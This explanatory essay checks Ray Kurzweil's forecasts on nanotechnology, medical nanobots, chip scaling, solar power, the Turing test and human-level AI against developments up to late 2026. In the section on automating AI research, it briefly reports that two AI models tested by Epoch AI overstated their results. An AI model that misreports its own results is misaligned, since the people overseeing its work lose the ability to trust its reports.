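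These experiments also show that Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was real but could be solved in practice. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool on bare silicon, and it released its carbon only 54 percent of the time. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin. Cowie and colleagues solved the opposite problem, getting the tool to leave its carbon behind, by preparing the surface first. Drexler was right that the choice of molecules could control the outcome, and none of these reactions required water.

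The tools are still a long way from an assembler. They work in an extreme vacuum at below minus 190 °C, and each one must be replaced once it has deposited its carbon. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, while a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²². Errors also accumulate. Building two four-carbon chains side by side took four steps with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, for about a 70 percent chance of completing all four without a mistake. Even at 97 percent per step, a hundred steps would succeed only about one time in twenty. The researchers can inspect each result and have removed a stray silicon atom, so error correction is possible, but a factory would have to do it automatically and on an enormous scale.

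The prediction of full MNT around 2025 did not come true. Even with a margin of a year, the predicted period ends this month, and nobody has an experimental assembler. These experiments follow the route Kurzweil described and use tools partly designed by the people he cited, but they have only reached the first few reactions.

### DNA machines and designed proteins

Molecular machines built from biological materials have advanced further, although Kurzweil considered these materials too weak for the final product. He did call DNA a promising building material, and mentioned a two-legged DNA robot with legs ten nanometres long. In 2006 researchers learned to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any small shape, a method called DNA origami. By 2017 a DNA robot could walk across a surface, pick up molecules and sort them into two groups, although each six-nanometre step took about five minutes.

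Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could start by designing proteins and use them to build better machines. Protein design is now a working technology, and David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that Baker's institute designed on a computer. The institute's researchers have also designed protein axles and rotors that fit together, but those parts had no motor to drive them in a chosen direction.

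Both technologies give precise control over molecular structure, which is part of what Kurzweil wanted. But the parts assemble themselves in liquid instead of being placed by an arm that a central computer directs, and scientists have to design each structure around how DNA or proteins behave. Neither technology can produce a laptop or a hot meal.

### How small medical robots have become

Kurzweil set the upper size limit for a nanobot at that of a red blood cell, which is seven or eight micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. The closest existing devices are either much larger or much simpler than the ones he described.

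| Device | Approximate size | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| DNA tube that releases a clotting protein at tumours (2018) | 90 nanometres long | Mice, with safety tests in pigs |
| Gel spheres that carry a cancer drug (2024) | 30 micrometres across | Mice |
| Programmable robot with its own computer (2025) | 300 micrometres long | Liquid in a laboratory |
| Magnetically steered drug capsule (2025) | One or two millimetres across | Pigs and sheep |
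| Magnetically steered camera that patients swallow | 27 millimetres long | People |

The programmable robot, from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan, comes closest to acting autonomously. It runs on light, measures temperature and changes how it swims in response. But it is about forty times as long as a red blood cell is wide, too large to pass through a capillary. The DNA tube is small enough to travel in blood, but it can only drift until it meets a particular protein and then open. No device is both as small as the tube and as programmable as the robot.

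The twenty-five years Kurzweil allowed for nanobots do not end until 2030. His prediction is already partly met, because the animal experiments cover some of what he predicted, particularly delivering drugs to a chosen place, but nothing in the table can repair DNA or replace a blood cell.

Messenger RNA vaccines, which billions of people have received, contain nanoparticles but are not evidence for MNT. Each particle is a ball of fatty molecules about 100 nanometres across that protects the RNA and helps it enter cells. Manufacturers mix the ingredients in liquid, and the particles form by themselves in slightly different sizes. Kurzweil distinguished nanoparticles from MNT in 2005, when he wrote that they come from "statistical manufacturing methods rather than assemblers". He was right that they would improve medicine.

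### What shrinking chips could predict

Kurzweil expected the length of chip features to shrink fourfold per decade, which would take them from 90 nanometres in 2005 to about 22 nanometres in 2015 and 6 nanometres in 2025.

Chip makers were selling "3-nanometre" processors by then, a smaller number than Kurzweil forecast, but these names stopped describing any particular part of a chip long ago. On Intel's 90-nanometre chips, the closest wires were 220 nanometres apart, centre to centre, and neighbouring transistor gates were 260 apart. On the 3-nanometre chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, those distances are about 23 and 48. The wires are therefore about ten times closer together and the gates about five times, while Kurzweil's rate implies sixteen times. The size he forecast fits one component, the upright silicon fins that carry the current, which are roughly 6 nanometres wide.

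The trend would not have produced assemblers by 2025 even if it had continued exactly. A cube of silicon 6 nanometres wide still contains about 10,000 atoms, with neighbouring atoms about 0.24 nanometres apart. Starting from 90 nanometres and shrinking fourfold each decade, features would not shrink to that spacing until the late 2040s. At Kurzweil's own rate, assemblers would therefore arrive more than twenty years after the date he gave, unless chemists found a shortcut.

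### Cheap solar power without assemblers

Solar power became cheap, as Kurzweil wanted, but without the nanotechnology he expected to make it so. In 2005 he put its cost at $2.75 per watt, apparently for the panels alone, and wrote that it would compete with other sources of grid electricity below $1. He named three companies, Nanosolar, Nanosys and Konarka, that hoped to reach that price with nanoscale materials. Nanosolar's chief executive was aiming for about fifty cents per watt by 2006. Kurzweil also quoted Smalley's hope that nanotechnology would make panels ten to a hundred times cheaper.

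Solar panels fell below $1 per watt around the end of 2011 and cost about ten cents per watt wholesale by 2025, about one twenty-seventh of Kurzweil's starting figure. Konarka went bankrupt in 2012 and Nanosolar closed the following year. Almost all panels still use crystalline silicon, as most did in 2005. They became cheaper because manufacturers, mostly in China, built enormous factories, cut thinner slices of silicon with less waste and improved the cells. Some modern cells contain layers only a nanometre or two thick, but factories deposit these over the whole surface at once.

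Kurzweil had cautioned that the companies might fail, but said that assemblers would make panels cheap in any case. Solar power did become cheap, as he forecast. His more extreme figure of a penny per square metre depended on molecular nanotechnology and remains far off, since a square metre of panel costs about $22 at ten cents per watt.

### The move to the 2030s

Kurzweil did not change his dates immediately. In an endorsement for *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of Drexler's first book, he saw a clear path to "the full realization of Drexler's concept" over "the next couple of decades", which still fits a date in the mid-2020s. By 2014 he had moved at least one part of the forecast, saying in a TED talk that nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries in twenty years, around 2034.

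The 2024 book puts the rest in the 2030s as well. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that Kurzweil now expects people to control the placement of individual atoms around that decade, which would let them print clothing, solar panels, meals and human organs. The tabletop assembler was to make much the same products by 2025. Kurzweil has also kept Drexler's materials. Nathaniel Rich (2024), in a New York Times review reposted as *New Book*, describes the plan as filling the blood with "self-replicating diamondoid robots", some of which would connect the brain to computers in the cloud.

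A delay of five to fourteen years is not unusual for a technology this ambitious. The expected date has at least come closer, since Kurzweil put it twenty years away in 2005 and six to fifteen years away in 2024. He can also argue that AI will speed up the design work, because he now expects human-level AI to arrive first.

The new medical dates leave very little time for testing, however. According to Nautilus, medical nanobots will follow within a decade of atom-by-atom manufacturing. In the excerpt published by Fortune, Kurzweil expects them to control hormone, nutrient and toxin levels in the blood, and even to do the work of some organs, in time for people to have largely overcome disease and aging by the end of the 2030s. If nanobots needed the ten and a half years of testing that successful drugs averaged in the 2010s, approval by the end of 2039 would require human trials to begin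 by about the middle of 2029, before the decade in which he expects the means to build them.

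## Strong AI, expected around 2029

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to arrive first and help to build strong AI, but AI has advanced without it. Physical ability matters to his forecast, even though he used "robotics" mainly to mean machine intelligence. In 2005 he counted physical ability as a fundamental part of intelligence, and noted that the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, contains more than half of the brain's neurons. By that standard, a machine that couldn't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher would fall short of human intelligence, even if it could prove any theorem.

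### What was due by 2029

Kurzweil gave the same date for strong AI, which exceeds human intelligence, and for a machine that passes the Turing test, which he compared to matching an average educated person. These are very different achievements, although he expected one to lead to the other.

Kurzweil expected machines to take longer to match the best people in every field than to pass the Turing test. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had proposed a test in which a member of the US National Academy questions a computer and a leading scientist from the same field, and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil expected machines to pass this test in some fields at about the same time as they passed the Turing test, and in the remaining fields during the 2030s. He did not expect human intelligence to multiply by billions until the mid-2040s.

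His 2024 wording is bolder. The New York Times review reposted as *New Book* quotes him as promising that by 2029 AI will be "better than all humans" in "every skill possessed by any human". This brings a goal for the 2030s forward to 2029, and the prediction would be false if even one person still beat every machine at a single skill. The new wording is closer to his 1999 forecast, which TIME describes as computers matching human intelligence in every domain by 2029.

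### Passing for human in conversation

In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed it in 1950, did not specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, and the result depends heavily on both.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments first released in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Judges who cannot tell the difference should choose the program about half the time. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In some conversations the researchers told the program only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In others they had it play an introverted young person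 who knew internet slang. They later ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results.

| Program | Length of chat | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 5 minutes | 36% |
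| GPT-4.5, with a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a character | 5 minutes | 38% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5, with a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a character | 15 minutes | 56% |

GPT-4.5 went from failing the Turing test to beating real people because of a change in its instructions, which did not make it more intelligent. Judges tended to trust whoever made typing mistakes or didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Kurzweil argued in 2005 that there was no simple way to pass, and that a machine would need the flexibility and subtlety of human intelligence. Passing in a short chat with a stranger seems to require less, though it requires a fluency that ELIZA lacks.

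In a later study, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and had the model write its own instructions for passing as human, instead of giving it a character written by researchers. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judges did worse than chance when they relied on language. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only five questions each on average. With so few games, the results are also consistent with judges being right up to two-thirds of the time.

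Speech has proved harder than text, although Kurzweil expected convincing voices and faces to come before convincing conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, judges took the best system for a human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for human English speakers. Some of the systems tested, such as GPT-4o, were already old by then.

In 2002 Kurzweil also bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass a much stricter Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median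 rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third person choose the judges, so Kapor can press for people who know how to expose a machine.

The bet is still open. Kurzweil can call an early session if he raises the money for it, and the final one is due in 2029. He did not claim victory when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014. He found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Forecasters gave him an 85 percent chance of winning, according to an undated reading of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

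Kurzweil's Turing test prediction has been partly met, about four years early. Machines can pass for human in ordinary text conversations, but they have not yet passed the test under the conditions Kurzweil agreed to.

### Matching the best people

AI has already helped to solve mathematical problems that the best human researchers had not. In November 2026 researchers used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A month earlier OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This was half of another Millennium Prize problem. Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics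 experts grappling with the AI revolution* that five outside experts accepted the proof. The experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof built on.

AI is much less reliable at doing AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. The agents are useful assistants, but they fail more often than a leading researcher would.

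In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. AI has done better in mathematics, probably in part because a computer can check every step of a proof, while developing a training method requires expensive experiments and good judgement about which ones to run.

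Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would match or exceed the best people in every field by the 2030s. It has done so in some fields.

### Robots in the home

Kurzweil designed a cartoon in which a man representing the human race writes signs listing what only people can do. In 2005 the signs still on the wall included reviewing a movie, translating speech, driving a car and cleaning a house. Kurzweil thought the language tasks were the hardest, and wrote that the era of strong AI would begin when those signs came down. He thought machines would probably be able to clean a house within ten years.

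Language models now translate speech and write passable film reviews, and Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Housecleaning has taken longer. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it still made mistakes. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, an employee was controlling it through a virtual-reality headset, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

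Robots do better in factories, where the work is more predictable. A humanoid made by the company Figure spent most of 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, but it was repeating the same job. Language models could learn from text that was already online, but robot makers have no comparable record of how hands move and what they feel, so they have to collect much of that data themselves.

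The house-cleaning prediction missed its date of 2015 and is only partly met now, because the robots are still experimental. This is also the main reason to doubt the 2024 prediction about every human skill, which is not yet due. For it to come true, robots would have to progress in three years from tidying a bedroom to outperforming the best surgeons, plumbers and gymnasts.

The expansion of human intelligence that Kurzweil predicts for the mid-2040s is not yet due either, and little of it has begun. Neuralink's brain implant, which began human trials in 2024, lets paralysed people move a computer cursor. It has 1,024 electrodes, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

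### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

Kurzweil expected affordable computers to match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and the software for strong AI to take about a decade longer, which put its arrival at around 2029.

Kurzweil estimated the hardware needed by scaling up from parts of the brain that engineers had already learned to imitate. Hans Moravec had calculated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to process images as the retina does. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer of neurons, so the whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Similar calculations from models of hearing and of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be safe. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020.

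Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, but hardware did not improve that quickly. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second by the company's count, which uses the least precise kind of arithmetic. That is less than a fifth of Kurzweil's figure, five years after his date. The delay mattered little, because companies train and run their best models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

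Kurzweil's predicted decade for the software depended on neuroscience. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the prediction to his claims that brain-scanning tools and the databases of their recordings were both doubling yearly, and that working models of the brain followed closely behind. He expected brain-scanning nanobots by the 2020s, and expected researchers to have detailed models of every brain region by the end of that decade.

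Brain scanning has not kept to that schedule. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of scanners outside the head was doubling every year by volume. At that rate, scans would have become a hundred times finer in each direction between 2005 and 2025, going from about a millimetre to a hundredth of a millimetre, roughly the size of a neuron. The best research scanners can now show details of about 0.4 millimetres. Scientists make finer maps by slicing dead tissue and photographing it with electron microscopes. They published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and one of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 2025. A human brain is more than a million times larger than the mouse sample.

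### The networks that came instead

Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each guess, a method called backpropagation adjusts the strength of the connections to make the next guess slightly better. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

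The units in neural networks are loosely modelled on brain cells, but the method by which they learn, backpropagation, did not come from scanning brains. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that it was not a feasible model of how the brain learns, because mammals do not seem to have the backward connections it requires. He also thought carbon nanotubes were the best bet for the next generation of computers, but the networks run on silicon chips descended from video game graphics chips.

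Kurzweil correctly predicted part of how AI would develop. He expected machines to educate themselves from the growing store of knowledge online, and he wrote that some of their methods would not be based on the brain. He had also known about neural networks for decades. In his 2024 book, he recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, while in high school. Rosenblatt's network had a single layer and could not recognize a letter if its size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would solve the problem, but died before he could test the idea. Kurzweil now compares early networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, a good idea that had to wait for better materials. Neural networks needed cheap computing and plenty of data.

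### The argument with Paul Allen

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that computers might continue to get faster, but argued that human-level software would first require a scientific understanding of how thinking works, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. Each discovery about the brain reveals more detail to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They doubted that AI researchers could avoid this problem, because existing programs did one job well and failed outside it. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

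Kurzweil replied a week later that the brain could not be as complicated as they claimed. He calculated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, only part of which describes the brain, and argued that the brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from simple patterns repeated many times. He also pointed to IBM's Watson program, which had just won the quiz show Jeopardy! and had got most of its knowledge by reading 200 million pages of text, without programmers entering it by hand.

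Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. A short set of instructions can build something very hard to understand. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists published a map of their connections in 1986, but they still can't fully reproduce its behaviour in a simulation. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that AI had to wait for this work. Kurzweil's point about Watson was better than his point about the genome, because AI became more general by learning from text. Engineers did not need to understand the brain, and they still don't fully understand the networks they have trained.

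### What computing trends could predict

Kurzweil's date has held up much better than those of most experts. He notes that a 2018 survey of AI researchers put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, and that the consensus on a leading forecasting website moved to 2029 only in May 2022. According to TIME, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also once thought human-level AI would take much longer. TIME describes a chart of computing power per dollar as the basis of Kurzweil's AI predictions.

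The fall in computing prices that Kurzweil charts explains only part of the growth in AI training. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 45 million times as much computation as training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the AI boom in 2012. If the amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil reports, it would have grown only about 235-fold over that period. The remaining factor of nearly 200,000 came mostly from companies spending far more money, running chips for longer and using them more efficiently.

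Kurzweil also underestimated how much an error in his figures would matter. He wrote that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, because the doublings would keep getting faster. If each doubling instead took a steady sixteen months, the ten extra doublings would take more than thirteen years. If his estimate were off by a factor of a million, the delay would be 27 years instead of the fifteen he calculated.

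Cheaper computing was still necessary, because nobody could have afforded to train GPT-4 at 2005 prices. Kurzweil can also argue that his theory predicts rising investment as a technology becomes more useful. But he did not predict how much companies would spend on training a single model, and the date depended on that spending at least as much as on the price of chips.
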